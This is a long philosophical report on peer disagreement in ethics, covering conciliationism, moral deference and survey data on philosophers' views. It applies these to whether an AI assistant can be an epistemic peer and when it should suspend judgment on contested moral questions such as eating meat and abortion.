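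This reply protects beliefs like "pain is bad" and "we should take care of our children." Few people deny them, and those who do probably don't share enough with you to count as peers.

Other disputes that seem moral turn out to be about facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because one thinks it deters murder and the other doesn't. They can be unsure whether the death penalty is justified while remaining confident about what would justify it.

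Some real moral disagreements between peers remain. Friends who agree about most of morality still differ over abortion, euthanasia or capital punishment, and philosophers differ over whether only its consequences make an action right or wrong. Vavova thinks peers should be agnostic about these questions and that this is not absurd. People have a lot at stake in moral questions, which encourages bias, and it is often unclear what would count as evidence, so a modest person should have been close to agnosticism before she met anyone who disagreed. She would also lose less than it seems by becoming agnostic, because philosophers with rival theories agree about many particular cases. Kant and Mill, for example, would both have condemned kicking puppies, Kant because it corrupts the person who does it and Mill because it hurts the puppy.

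Rowland argues that conciliationism applies to more moral disagreements than Vavova allows. Two people who respect each other's moral judgment and agree about most things might trace their dispute over animals to a basic intuition that only one of them has. On Vavova's account, they have no independent reason to treat each other as peers because their disagreement is so fundamental. Rowland replies that their wide agreement elsewhere gives them one. Anyone who denies this must hold that you can't regard someone as a peer on a question until you know how she thinks about it. But then you couldn't have regarded your friend as a peer about the dinner bill, and conciliationism would lose its best example.

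Rowland seems to be right about this. If so, being fundamental doesn't protect a moral belief. The belief that pain is bad is safe because almost nobody whose judgment we have reason to trust denies it.

### Convictions to keep whoever dissents

Setiya holds that you may keep some moral convictions however many people reject them. Rowland presents Setiya's case using a community whose members share all your non-moral beliefs and are as intelligent as you are, but who think we should brutally kill innocent people for the pleasure of the many. Setiya thinks conciliationism would require you to doubt your own view, and objects that "we should not defer to moral monsters but condemn them".

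Vavova and Rowland both reply that you have no reason to regard such people as peers. As Rowland puts it, sharing your non-moral beliefs doesn't show that they have good moral judgment, just as being good at mental arithmetic doesn't show that someone is good at physics.

That deals with strangers, but a trusted friend would be harder to dismiss. Suppose someone who has agreed with you about morality for twenty years says there is nothing wrong with torturing a cat for fun. By Vavova's own comparison, a like-minded friend's opinion should trouble you more than anyone else's. Vavova asks what reason you could have for thinking that someone who denies that pain is bad is as likely as you to be right about morality. Twenty years of agreement seem to be such a reason, and you can't set them aside merely because your friend is wrong about torturing cats.

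Conciliationists can give a better answer by borrowing Christensen's explanation of the carefully checked restaurant bill. Before this conversation, you would have expected that a trusted friend who said torturing cats isn't wrong was joking, ill or testing you. That expectation assumes only that sane people very rarely say this sincerely, not that torturing cats is wrong.

The answer makes your confidence depend partly on what other people think. If millions of otherwise decent people sincerely came to approve of torturing cats, the explanation would fail and a conciliationist would have to become less confident, but Setiya would not. Many readers will side with Setiya, though people have felt just as certain of moral views that later generations found appalling.

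Vavova quotes Setiya's concession that some ethical questions are so controversial and difficult that we should doubt we have answered them correctly. Setiya and the conciliationists agree about those questions. An assistant could therefore follow Setiya on cruelty and still suspend judgment on whether eating meat is wrong, if that is one of them.

### Whether contested moral beliefs are knowledge

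The judgment that homosexuality is morally permissible, an example from Fritz and McPherson's *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, is harder to classify than the cruelty or meat examples. Many people reject it, but it is natural to think that their disagreement wouldn't make a rational person who accepts it much less confident. A conciliationist can agree only if she has independent reason to trust her own side more.

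In 2008 Sarah McGrath (a different philosopher from the author of *Being Neutral*) argued that on contested moral questions we have no such reason. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out the argument:

1. A belief isn't knowledge if other people deny it and you have no more reason to suspect a mistake in them than in yourself.
2. Our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions are like that.
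3. So those beliefs aren't knowledge.

The first premise adapts Sidgwick's condition. McGrath supports the second by contrasting moral disputes with public disputes about evolution or global warming, where you can find out that nearly all the experts are on one side. In many fields you can also identify experts by their record, as you can with weather forecasters. Ethics has no undisputed "independent check" on who is getting things right, and philosophers still disagree after centuries of study. Some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but McGrath thinks we can't tell who they are.

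A belief can fall short of knowledge and still be reasonable, so the conclusion alone wouldn't stop an assistant from believing that eating meat is wrong. Sherman points out that the second premise is more troubling, because if you have no more reason to suspect your opponents than yourself, the equal weight view requires you to treat them all as peers.

Sherman points out that under this rule, someone who sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning would have to become confident that it is wrong, because a large majority of Americans think so. If the count included opinion worldwide, you might have to become unsure whether women should be treated as men's equals, and if it also included past generations, whether slavery is wrong.

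King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that the second premise lacks adequate support and is probably false. According to Sherman, McGrath replied by granting that the abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better placed to judge the issue than their opponents, because money from the slave trade had probably distorted their opponents' judgment. Nobody can check this against a list of correct moral answers, but financial interests distort judgment about other things, so it is reasonable to expect the same in ethics. McGrath still doubts that in any present controversy one side so clearly depends on bias, false information or bad arguments.

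Sherman proposes same-sex marriage and equality between men and women as examples. According to Rowland, Sherman argues that opponents of equality tend to hold their views dogmatically, favour the status quo and suffer from cognitive biases. Rowland doubts that this case is strong enough. Many supporters of equality are dogmatic too, and rejecting the status quo is no merit in itself, since an egoist can also claim to reject it. The charge of bias would help Sherman's argument, but it needs better evidence.

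Both sides of the debate over eating meat can make the same kind of argument. Vegetarians can say that enjoying meat distorts their opponents' judgment, as profit distorted the slave traders'. Meat-eaters can reply that people who have given up a pleasure have a motive for believing the sacrifice was necessary. An assistant doesn't eat, but it learned from people who do, so it may have picked up the biases of either side.

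Other critics reject the demand for an independent check. Rowland reports an argument by Jason Decker and Daniel Groll about young-Earth creationists, who regard their pastors as the experts on the Earth's age and may believe that God planted the fossils to mislead us. No check on the experts would satisfy both sides, but biologists still know that the Earth is millions of years old.

Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, objects that the demand would imply that we don't know slavery is wrong, because many people in the recent past thought it permissible. We have much stronger reasons to believe that we know this than to accept the demand, so we should reject it. This is a convincing reply to McGrath's argument as a general claim about moral knowledge. It is less useful for eating meat, because very few people are as sure about that as nearly everyone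 is about slavery.

Fakhri makes a similar comparison when a single peer disagrees. On this view, you should suspend judgment or substantially revise your belief only if your reasons for thinking the other person is your peer are about as strong as your reasons for thinking she has made a mistake. But if your reasons for thinking she is mistaken include your arguments about meat, the comparison conflicts with Independence.

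### Taking moral beliefs from other people

Suppose you become a vegetarian only because a friend tells you that eating meat is wrong. You don't know why it is wrong, but you trust her. Many philosophers, called *pessimists about moral deference*, think there is something defective about this, although there is nothing defective about trusting her about a shop's closing time. If they are right, it may seem that you should also ignore other people's moral opinions when they conflict with yours.

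Fritz argues in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* that this doesn't follow. When someone rejects your moral belief, you can become less confident, suspend judgment or switch to the other person's belief. Only switching is deference, because it is the only response in which you hold a moral belief on the basis of someone else's. Step 1 asks an assistant to suspend judgment, so an objection to deference doesn't yet count against that step.

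The most developed form of pessimism comes from Alison Hills, who holds that moral belief should aim at understanding. To understand why lying is wrong, you have to be able to explain it in your own words and apply the explanation to new cases. Someone who accepts a pastor's word that lying is wrong may know that it is, but can't do these things. Hills applies the same argument to disagreement. Facts about how factory farms treat animals could help explain why eating meat is wrong, so they are a good reason to change your mind. Hills thinks you shouldn't revise your moral beliefs just because someone disagrees, since the fact that they think eating meat is wrong doesn't help explain why it would be.

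Fritz answers with an example of two careful thinkers, Ephraim and Wanda, who both base their moral beliefs on explanatory evidence. The only difference is that Wanda becomes slightly less confident in a belief, without giving it up, when she learns that the great majority of people who have considered the evidence for longer reject it. She can still explain her beliefs, apply them to new cases and act for the right reasons, so her modesty does not reduce her understanding.

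Suspending judgment on a claim prevents you from understanding why it is true, since that understanding requires believing it. But Hills has to allow people to suspend judgment on a difficult question while they think about it, which also leaves them without that understanding. Fritz adds that someone who aims at understanding must also want to avoid merely seeming to understand something false. Suspending judgment because reliable people disagree can help them avoid this.

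Robert Howell bases pessimism on virtue instead. A borrowed moral belief may come without the feelings and motives that a virtuous person would have, and it may fit badly with the borrower's other beliefs. Fritz replies that someone who suspends judgment has weakened a belief of her own rather than borrowed one, and that this is more likely to remove an inconsistency than to create one.

Pessimists then have to explain why other people's opinions can lead you to suspend judgment but not to adopt a moral belief. Fritz suggests that disagreement might determine your credence, while outright moral belief has stricter requirements. You could then have a high credence that eating meat is wrong because most people you trust think so, but not believe it until you understood why. This is only a sketch, but it shows that the pessimists' position needn't be arbitrary.

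Pessimism would affect an assistant more when experts lean heavily one way. If most of its peers reject its view, conciliationism can require it to adopt theirs, and a pessimist would object to this deference. The objection also applies to users who adopt whatever moral view an assistant gives them, so it is relevant to step 4.

### An assistant without a side

Elga's answer works for Ann because she already has views about souls, infants and rights. An assistant might have no such views, or it might have ones it acquired in training.

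Suppose developers could build an assistant with no moral beliefs, and a user asked it about abortion. It couldn't discount anyone's opinion because of their views on souls and rights, since it would have no views of its own to compare them with. It would also have no reasons of its own to rely on where conciliationism doesn't apply. It would therefore have no belief about abortion, though it wouldn't have given one up, because it had none to begin with.

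Gratuitous cruelty is a harder case for such an assistant. It would have no moral beliefs in common with anyone, so it couldn't say that Clarisse's moral judgment is worse than other people's. It could only count opinions. It would condemn gratuitous cruelty because nearly everyone does, but in a society where nearly everyone approved of slavery, the same method would lead it to approve of slavery. It would be deferring without understanding, which pessimists about moral deference criticize. It would also need to decide whose opinions to count, and it is hard to see how it could do that without any view about what good moral judgment is like.

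An assistant with no moral beliefs would be neutral about abortion, but it would also be unreliable about cruelty. Developers who want it to condemn cruelty for good reasons have to let it hold some moral beliefs.

### An assistant with trained beliefs

An assistant that learned from human writing will probably have many connected moral beliefs, or at least answer as if it did. Like nearly everyone, it will treat pain as bad and kindness as good, so it will have no reason to trust the few people who sincerely approve of gratuitous cruelty. It can therefore condemn such cruelty without breaking the conciliatory rule.

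On abortion, the result depends on how the assistant treats its related beliefs. Suppose its training left it agreeing with Ann about souls, infants and rights. If it treats only abortion as in dispute, it can use those beliefs to dismiss Beth and everyone who thinks like her, and conclude that Ann is right about abortion too. Another company could train an assistant to agree with Beth and dismiss Ann by the same reasoning, so the answer a user got would depend on which company's assistant she used.

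Ann's upbringing may have shaped her beliefs in much the same way, but developers can retrain an assistant and see which of its beliefs change together. If the training that made the assistant doubt the existence of souls also made it favour abortion rights, its view on souls is not independent evidence that it is right about abortion. The developers therefore have good reason not to let it discount people's views on one of these linked issues because they disagree with it about another.

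If the assistant instead counts the whole cluster of questions as part of the dispute, it has to set aside its beliefs about all of them. It still shares many other moral beliefs with both Ann and Beth, so it has reason to trust each of them. *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* uses this side of its dilemma as an objection to conciliationism, but it seems acceptable for an assistant to suspend judgment about abortion. The further result, that the assistant must also give up secure beliefs, doesn't follow for cruelty unless people it has reason to trust sincerely approve of cruelty.

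If the developers' own beliefs are the ones that matter, the developers are in Ann's position and will find it easy to dismiss people like Beth. If most of a company's staff share a political outlook, the colleagues they count as peers will mostly agree with them about abortion, and they may mistake that agreement for a general consensus. They would have to ask people outside the company to find out how divided opinion is.

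### Which questions stay open to a verdict

An assistant that follows the conciliatory rule can still take sides on many moral questions. It can say that gratuitous cruelty and slavery are wrong and that parents should care for their children, because almost nobody it has reason to trust disagrees.

An assistant can take a side on some contested questions if it has evidence, independent of the moral view in dispute, that the other side's judgment is unreliable. Abolitionists had such evidence about people who profited from slavery. But an assistant can't dismiss opponents of same-sex relationships as prejudiced merely because it disagrees with them. It would need evidence that their view rests on false factual claims, or on a bias that its own side doesn't share.

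When people disagree about a policy only because they disagree about its effects, the assistant can tell them what is known about the effects and what follows from the principles they share. If good evidence showed that the death penalty didn't deter murder, the assistant could tell someone who supported it purely as a deterrent that this reason fails. But the assistant would still have no verdict to give someone who thinks murderers deserve to die.

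The rule leaves the least room for a verdict when people disagree about one moral question but agree about most others. This is often true of euthanasia, and of abortion when the people who disagree are closer together than Ann and Beth. Eating meat may be the clearest example, because it divides people who would otherwise trust one another's moral judgment.

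## What a divided profession is evidence of

Step 2 of the argument says that moral experts are divided on many moral questions. We can check this for philosophers with the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 people, who were either regular members of philosophy departments in the United States, the United Kingdom and four other countries or philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey, and more than half of those worked in the United States. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

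| Question | More common answer | Less common answer | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat in ordinary circumstances | Permissible, 48% | Wrong, 45% | about 1,760 |
| Abortion in the first trimester, no special circumstances | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% | about 1,120 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% | about 1,120 |
| Turning a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | Turn it, 63% | Don't turn it, 13% | about 1,740 |

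The 45 percent of philosophers who think eating meat is wrong combines vegetarians and vegans. Only this question divides philosophers about evenly. On the trolley problem, nearly a quarter gave some other answer, but those who picked a side favoured turning the trolley by almost five to one.

The public is much more divided about abortion than philosophers are. *Peer Disagreement*, a handout for a philosophy course, lists figures for the United States beside the philosophers' figures, with 54 percent calling abortion permissible and 40 percent calling it wrong. If the experts in step 2 are moral philosophers, the step holds for eating meat but not for abortion or the death penalty. An assistant that suspends judgment on abortion needs a different reason, such as that the philosophers' majority is poor evidence.

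The three-point lead on meat is also fragile. More than three-quarters of the philosophers invited didn't complete the survey. Correcting for gender and area of specialization moved the meat figures by less than a point, but those who didn't complete it may have differed in other ways. Which side is ahead depends on whom you count as an expert. Among specialists in normative ethics, 49 percent favoured vegetarianism or veganism, which is probably enough to reverse the lead. Bourget and Chalmers cite an earlier study in which 60 percent of ethicists and 45 percent of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively.

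### What the votes would show if errors were independent

Suppose you start with even odds on a yes-or-no question and then learn what some experts think. Each is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. Every expert who accepts the claim multiplies the odds on it by *r*/(1 − *r*), and every expert who rejects it divides the odds by the same amount. Opposed opinions cancel, so only the lead matters:

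odds on the claim = (*r* / (1 − *r*))^(votes for − votes against)

If *r* is 0.6, each net vote multiplies the odds by 1.5. Three net votes turn even odds into 3.4 to 1, a probability of about 77 percent. The result is the same whether the experts voted 3 to 0 or 501 to 498.

Kelly uses this kind of reasoning to resist skepticism about philosophy. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (Jaksland 2022) discusses an example in which 50 people, each 60 percent likely to be right, split 30 to 20. The majority is then more than 98 percent likely to be right. Yet Rowland and the course handout both count a 60/40 split as even enough for suspending belief. The percentage alone can't settle whether to suspend belief, because the size of the group also matters. On the same assumptions, the majority is 60 percent likely to be right if the vote is 3 to 2, and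 practically certain to be right if it is 300 to 200.

The formula gives an absurd result when applied to eating meat. Three percent of 1,700 respondents, rounding down, is 51 net votes. At *r* = 0.6, that makes the odds about a billion to one that eating meat is permissible. A three-point lead in a survey doesn't justify that much confidence about anything.

The formula's assumptions also fit the survey badly. If each of 1,700 philosophers had an independent 60 percent chance of being right, about 1,020 of them, give or take 40, should have chosen the right answer. The split among those who picked a side was closer to 880 to 820, which would practically never happen if those assumptions held.

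Lowering *r* doesn't solve the problem by itself, although philosophers may be hardly better than a coin toss on this question. Even at *r* = 0.51, a lead of 51 independent votes would make it 88 percent likely that the majority was right, which is still a lot to conclude from so narrow a lead. We have to drop the assumption that the votes are independent.

### Why philosophers go wrong together

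Jaksland borrows from the political scientist Krishna Ladha, who says voters' opinions go together when they share information, talk to one another, or follow the same schools of thought and leading figures, as philosophers do. Brandon Carey and Jonathan Matheson, who doubt that majorities in philosophy mean much, point to people who attended the same school, took the same classes and had the same adviser. If a widely taught paper on animal ethics contains an unnoticed mistake, everyone it persuaded is wrong for the same reason. The same is true of a mistaken intuition that most people share, such as a feeling that a pig's pain matters less than a dog's.

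Specialists' views also depend on who enters the field. In the survey, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have converted some of them, but religious people are also more likely to choose the subject. Similarly, people who already care about animals may be more likely to become ethicists, so ethicists' greater opposition to eating meat may not come from studying ethics.

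Selection may also explain part of the large majority on abortion. Respondents' views on abortion and on God were strongly correlated (−0.65), and only 19 percent of respondents were theists. If philosophy attracted as many religious people as other occupations do, the majority would probably be smaller, even though the arguments about abortion would be the same.

The quality of the evidence philosophers share also limits how reliable their majority view can be. Jaksland borrows a model from Dietrich and List in which voters judge a body of evidence that may be misleading. Suppose even a perfect reader of the arguments would reach the truth only 85 percent of the time, and each philosopher has a 78.5 percent chance of reading them as the perfect reader would. If philosophers' misreadings are independent, the majority view in a group of 94 will be right almost exactly 85 percent of the time.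 The majority view in a group of 931 can't do better, because adding readers doesn't improve the evidence.

A simple calculation shows how much information correlation removes. If every pair of *n* voters has the same correlation *c* between their errors, the group is worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent voters. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,700 philosophers are worth about ten, and a million would be worth about the same. A three-point lead among ten voters is about a third of a vote, so at *r* = 0.6 it raises your confidence from 50 percent to about 53. A 60/40 split is worth two net votes, or 69 percent. Philosophers' 69-point lead on abortion is worth about seven, or 94 percent, though less if opinions on abortion largely follow opinions on God.

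These figures depend on a correlation that nobody has measured. Jaksland suggests estimating it by asking philosophers many questions and checking how often each pair agrees. Philosophers' reliability is harder to estimate because they have settled so few disputes.

Jaksland is nevertheless fairly optimistic about majorities. If the average correlation is below 0.1 and philosophers are individually between 78 and 90 percent reliable in reading the evidence, a large group's majority will outperform its average member by at least 5 percent, however the correlations are distributed. If the average correlation is above 0.15, that guaranteed advantage falls to 3 percent or less. But this result concerns how often majorities are right overall, counting narrow and wide ones together. Someone who knows that the vote on meat was nearly tied should trust the majority much less than someone who knows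 only that there was a majority. Jaksland assumes high reliability because the skeptical argument is aimed at philosophers who were entitled to their beliefs until they met disagreement, and who must therefore have been fairly reliable. A newcomer deciding whether to trust philosophers can't take that for granted.

### Whether a copied opinion counts

The calculation gives dependent opinions less weight than independent ones. Elga and Kelly both accept this, though they disagree about much else. In Christensen's example, if 117 people independently reject something that you and three others believe, you should probably reconsider. The case for reconsidering is far weaker if 116 of them merely took the word of the 117th.

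Jennifer Lackey disputes the general principle. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with the example of a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at the papers of three equally good students. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems Chad's answer should count for nothing.

Lackey replies that what his agreement shows depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working first, his agreement is some evidence that she made no mistake. If he only considered whether she was good at logic, it is some evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, he was being irrational, so he isn't her peer. We then don't need a special principle about dependence to explain why his answer adds nothing.

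Barnett replies that this last move works only if peers must be equally rational. This report defines peers as people who are equally likely to be right. By that definition, Chad is Beth's peer even when he copies her blindly, because he is right whenever she is. Chad's answer still adds no evidence, and only his dependence on Beth explains why.

Barnett also gives an example in which nobody copies anyone else. Dawn judges the sex of chicks by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by their walk. Both methods are 90 percent reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chick is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are still equally likely, because once you know what one of the millions thinks, you know what they all think.

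Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted one person's opinion from another's before hearing it. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six. Their agreement leaves you 83 percent confident if Chad always copies Beth, but 96 percent confident if they are independent. Most real cases fall in between. Barnett describes students who never copy but tend to get the same questions wrong because their teacher explains some topics well and others badly.

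Moral philosophers are more like those students than like Chad. A student who adopts her teacher's view of animals has usually looked for objections to it and might have ended up rejecting it. Lackey is right that the student's opinion counts for something, and Barnett can agree, because you couldn't have been certain in advance what she would conclude. But her opinion counts for less than a fully independent one would.

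Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be if the thinkers were independent. Barnett's example is a pair whose strengths lie in different areas, so they seldom make the same mistake. In ethics, a conclusion that utilitarians and their usual opponents both reach may be better supported than one reached by the same number of people who are all utilitarians, a difference that a headcount would miss.

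### Whether moral philosophers are moral experts

The calculations so far give each philosopher a better than even chance of being right. There is a reasonable case for this, since moral philosophers know arguments that most people have never heard and have practice at noticing when a principle has consequences its supporters would reject. If you think we may eat animals because they are less intelligent than we are, for example, a philosopher will ask whether we may also eat human infants. Someone who has had to answer that question seems more likely to be right about eating meat than someone who has never considered it.

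A critic can accept all this and still doubt that philosophers reach better verdicts. Skill in argument helps people get from premises to conclusions, but moral premises often rest on intuitions about cases. Because there is no independent check on these intuitions, as McGrath points out, a philosopher with a mistaken one about animals can defend it for decades without finding out. Christensen adds that for a question like abortion, it isn't clear which traits make a person likely to answer correctly. Philosophical training might mainly help people defend the views they already had.

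The PhilPapers survey tested how stable philosophers' intuitions are. Besides the trolley question, it asked whether you should push a man off a footbridge if that would save five people on the track below, and it varied which question came first. Among respondents who picked a side, 89 percent would turn the trolley when that question came first and 78 percent when it came second. The difference came mainly from people who wouldn't push the man. Of these, 84 percent would turn the trolley when that question came first, but only 67 percent when it came second. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had earlier found order effects on such questions in both philosophers and other people.

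The order of the questions has nothing to do with whether you should turn the trolley, so at least some of these philosophers reached their verdicts for a reason unrelated to whether those verdicts were true. They may still have been reasoning well, since someone who has just refused to kill one man to save five has some reason to refuse again.

The result doesn't show that philosophers' moral opinions are generally unstable. Most respondents would turn the trolley whichever order the questions came in. Bourget and Chalmers also compared every pair of questions in the survey and found only one other equally clear effect, which didn't involve eating meat. The test also doesn't show whether philosophers are right more often than other people, because that would require knowing the right answers.

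An assistant can therefore rely on philosophers more for testing arguments than for choosing premises. They are probably better than most people at showing that an argument for eating meat fails, or that a principle would also permit something terrible. It is much less clear that they are better at deciding which premises to accept, and the verdicts they give in surveys depend on both abilities.

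### A hard question or an unreliable method

Philosophers might remain split over eating meat because the question is hard. The considerations on each side may be nearly balanced, or some evidence may be missing, such as what it is like to be a chicken. Alternatively, their method may be unreliable on questions of this kind. Christensen supports the unreliability explanation on the grounds that reliable methods of inquiry tend to produce agreement. If people in a field go on disagreeing, they are probably not forming their beliefs reliably. A member of the field therefore shouldn't be confident in her answers to its controversial questions without reason to think she is an exception.

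This argument is stronger for the disputed questions than for ethics as a whole. Nobody surveys philosophers on whether slavery is wrong, because they agree that it is. A field can be reliable in general and still be split over unsettled questions. Philosophers also don't divide evenly on every controversy, since large majorities agree about abortion and capital punishment.

Philosophers seldom change their minds. Among those who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most views changed by less than two percentage points. This is consistent with their method being unreliable, but also with the questions being hard and nobody having produced a decisive new argument in those eleven years.

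Suppose someone who has never thought about eating meat learns only that philosophers are split 48 to 45. If the question is hard but the method is sound, she should put the chances at about even and suspend judgment. She should also take the arguments on both sides seriously, since reliable people find each side's convincing. If philosophers later came to favour one side by 80 percent to 20, she would have good reason to believe that side. She could already follow the majority on abortion, with some allowance for how religious belief affects the figures.

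If the method is unreliable, the newcomer learns almost nothing from the disagreement. Matheson, in *Disagreement: Idealized and Everyday*, points out that splitting the difference between two equally unreliable peers makes no sense. Two broken thermometers that read 10 and 30 degrees give you no reason to think it is 20. The newcomer should still suspend judgment on meat, but only because she had no view to begin with. A later consensus wouldn't help her, and neither does the majority on abortion.

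If she then tries to work out the answer herself by reading the same arguments as the philosophers and testing them against the same kinds of intuition, she is using the method that failed them. An assistant that learned ethics from their writings may be doing the same. To do better, she would need a source of evidence they lacked or some way of correcting their mistakes.

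## Whether an AI is anyone's epistemic peer

According to step 3 of the argument, an assistant is no better placed than the experts to answer the moral questions that divide them. This can be true even if the assistant is better placed than some of its users. An assistant may be much more likely to be right about eating meat than a user who has never thought about it, yet less likely to be right than a philosopher who has studied the question for thirty years.

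If a peer is someone as likely as you to be right, the older requirements for being a peer, which are equal evidence, ability and freedom from bias, matter only as signs of accuracy. Developers still need those signs because they have no established set of correct moral answers to check an assistant against.

### Evidence, ability and bias

In *¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?*, Murcia Carbonell (2024) asks whether an AI that produces belief-like answers can be a peer. Murcia Carbonell grants that it can match people on evidence if the evidence is public. In the main example, a taxi driver, Javier, compares his own route to the airport with Google Maps' route. Maps draws on the records of many other drivers, but Javier could phone a colleague or listen to the traffic news. The arguments about eating meat are public in this sense, and an assistant has taken in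 more of them than any philosopher has.

An assistant lacks experience, one of seven differences between language models and human judges listed in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This may matter less than it seems when the question is whether to eat meat, since philosophers have no experience of being a pig either, and people have described hunger, pain and slaughterhouses at length. Moral intuitions are a bigger problem. Philosophers treat their own intuitions about a case as evidence, but an assistant has only reports of other people's. Those reports may do just as well if intuitions are evidence because they are usually right, but if an intuition is evidence only for the person who has it, the assistant lacks evidence that every philosopher has.

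A lack of general ability no longer keeps an AI from being an epistemic peer. By late 2026 AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and a system that can do this can follow any argument in the literature on animal ethics.

An AI system's skill at mathematics doesn't show that it is equally good at ethics. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that developers improve models by using good verifiers, because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nothing comparable can check the claim that a pig's interest in living outweighs our interest in eating it. A model could therefore be better than any philosopher at working out what follows from a premise, but no better at choosing premises.

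Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that "intelligence" and "freedom from bias" can apply to an AI without misdescribing it. But in a plain sense, an answer is biased if something unrelated to the truth pushes it one way. An assistant wouldn't have to give up meat if eating it were wrong, but its developer may prefer answers that offend few customers. That preference would push the assistant towards saying that reasonable people disagree about eating meat. An assistant that had carefully suspended judgment might say the same, so users couldn't tell from the answer whether it came from that preference or from careful thought.

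### Measuring moral reliability

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 studies published between 2020 and 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, often the judgments of paid online workers or of experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that researchers can't obtain this kind of moral "ground truth" except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions.

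Combining many people's judgments doesn't solve the problem, since different methods give different results and some results are inconsistent. Suppose three people agree that eating meat is wrong if and only if animal pain matters as much as ours and farm animals suffer badly. The first person accepts both claims, the second accepts only the claim about pain, and the third accepts only the claim about farms. Each claim then has majority support, but two of the three deny that eating meat is wrong, so a model scored against the majority would have to contradict itself to get full marks.

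In seven of the studies, people compared moral reasoning by models and humans. In several of these, they rated the models' reasoning at least as highly as human reasoning in particular contexts. These ratings measure how good the reasoning seems, so persuasive but mistaken reasoning would also score well.

Snoswell and colleagues propose instead testing whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This is a sensible standard for an adviser, but it is closer to the older definition of a peer than to the likelihood definition. A thoughtful vegetarian and a thoughtful meat-eater could both meet it, even though one of them is wrong about whether eating meat is acceptable.

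A model's consistency provides some information about its accuracy. Suppose a developer asks a model many yes-or-no moral questions, each in two wordings, and the two answers contradict each other for 20 percent of the questions. One answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 10 percent of all the answers are wrong, whatever the moral truth is. Snoswell and colleagues describe the results of several consistency studies as discouraging. But fanatics can be consistent too, so even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model was accurate.

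Another gap in the testing is that nearly all the studies gave models short cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model. A user who asks whether eating meat is wrong has also done that work, so the gap matters more when a user asks for a week of dinner plans and the assistant would have to notice the moral question for itself.

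Developers could also test an assistant on settled moral questions. If it condemns slavery and cruelty, philosophers seem to have some reason to trust its judgment about eating meat, just as friends who agree about most of morality have reason to trust each other. But those answers appear many times in the modern writing that a model is trained on. A harder test would be to train a model only on text from before the movement to abolish slavery and see whether it condemned slavery. Even that would test it on a question we think we know the answer to, and the result might not carry over to eating meat.

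Philosophers have no record of correct answers on disputed moral questions either, so the lack of an answer key doesn't show that an assistant is less accurate than they are. Developers don't know how accurate either side is. That may be enough for Pasnau to count the two as peers. Christensen's standard is stricter, but developers can meet it by pointing to the philosophers' skill with arguments and their agreement with the rest of us on most moral questions.

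### Answers without beliefs

Murcia Carbonell allows that a machine can match a person in ability if we judge by results. You can't tell from a stack of clean plates whether a person or a dishwasher cleaned them. But Murcia Carbonell also requires full disclosure, meaning that peers must be able to share the evidence and arguments behind their answers. An AI fails this condition because nobody can trace how it reached its answer, and because the answer blends many people's opinions and belongs to nobody in particular. The AI gives the most widely accepted opinion and can't defend it. When challenged, it offers a different answer, cites an authority or says that it is only a machine.

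Murcia Carbonell also denies that an AI asserts anything, because it neither knows nor believes what it produces and makes no commitment to defend it. If that is right, step 4 may not apply to assistants, because it is a rule about assertion.

The objection that an AI cannot defend its answers is weaker for current assistants, which can argue for a position at length and respond to criticism. A better version is that their arguments may not be what produced their answers. None of the 69 studies surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models' justifications grounded their verdicts. But people also invent reasons after the fact, and Murcia Carbonell accepts that a scholar can treat David Hume as a peer, although Hume can no longer answer questions.

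Two parties can also be equally likely to be right without fully disclosing their reasoning. If Javier's route and the one on Maps were each faster half the time, he would have reason to doubt his own whenever they differed, even if he never learned how Maps chose its route. Murcia Carbonell's arguments are designed for factual questions. In a note, Murcia Carbonell leaves moral questions for another occasion but predicts the same conclusion. The paper ends by allowing that an AI system might be a "doxastic equal", whose answers stand in for the opinions of the people it learned from and tend to be closer to correct than chance.

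### Aumann's theorem and pseudo-disagreement

Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that language models can't really disagree with anyone. The argument starts from a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two doctors each think there is a 50 percent chance that a patient has an infection. Each runs a separate test that is right 80 percent of the time. One result is positive and the other negative, so one doctor now puts the chance at 80 percent and the other at 20 percent. When they share these figures, each can work out the other's test result. The tests are equally reliable and their results conflict, so both doctors return to 50 percent.

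More generally, suppose two people start with the same probabilities and update them correctly. Their credences in a claim A are then

q₁ = P(A | what the first person observed)

q₂ = P(A | what the second person observed)

Aumann proved that if these credences are common knowledge, then q₁ = q₂. "Common knowledge" means that both people know the two credences, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Konigsberg takes the theorem to show that disagreement is valuable because it is a sign that someone has evidence you lack.

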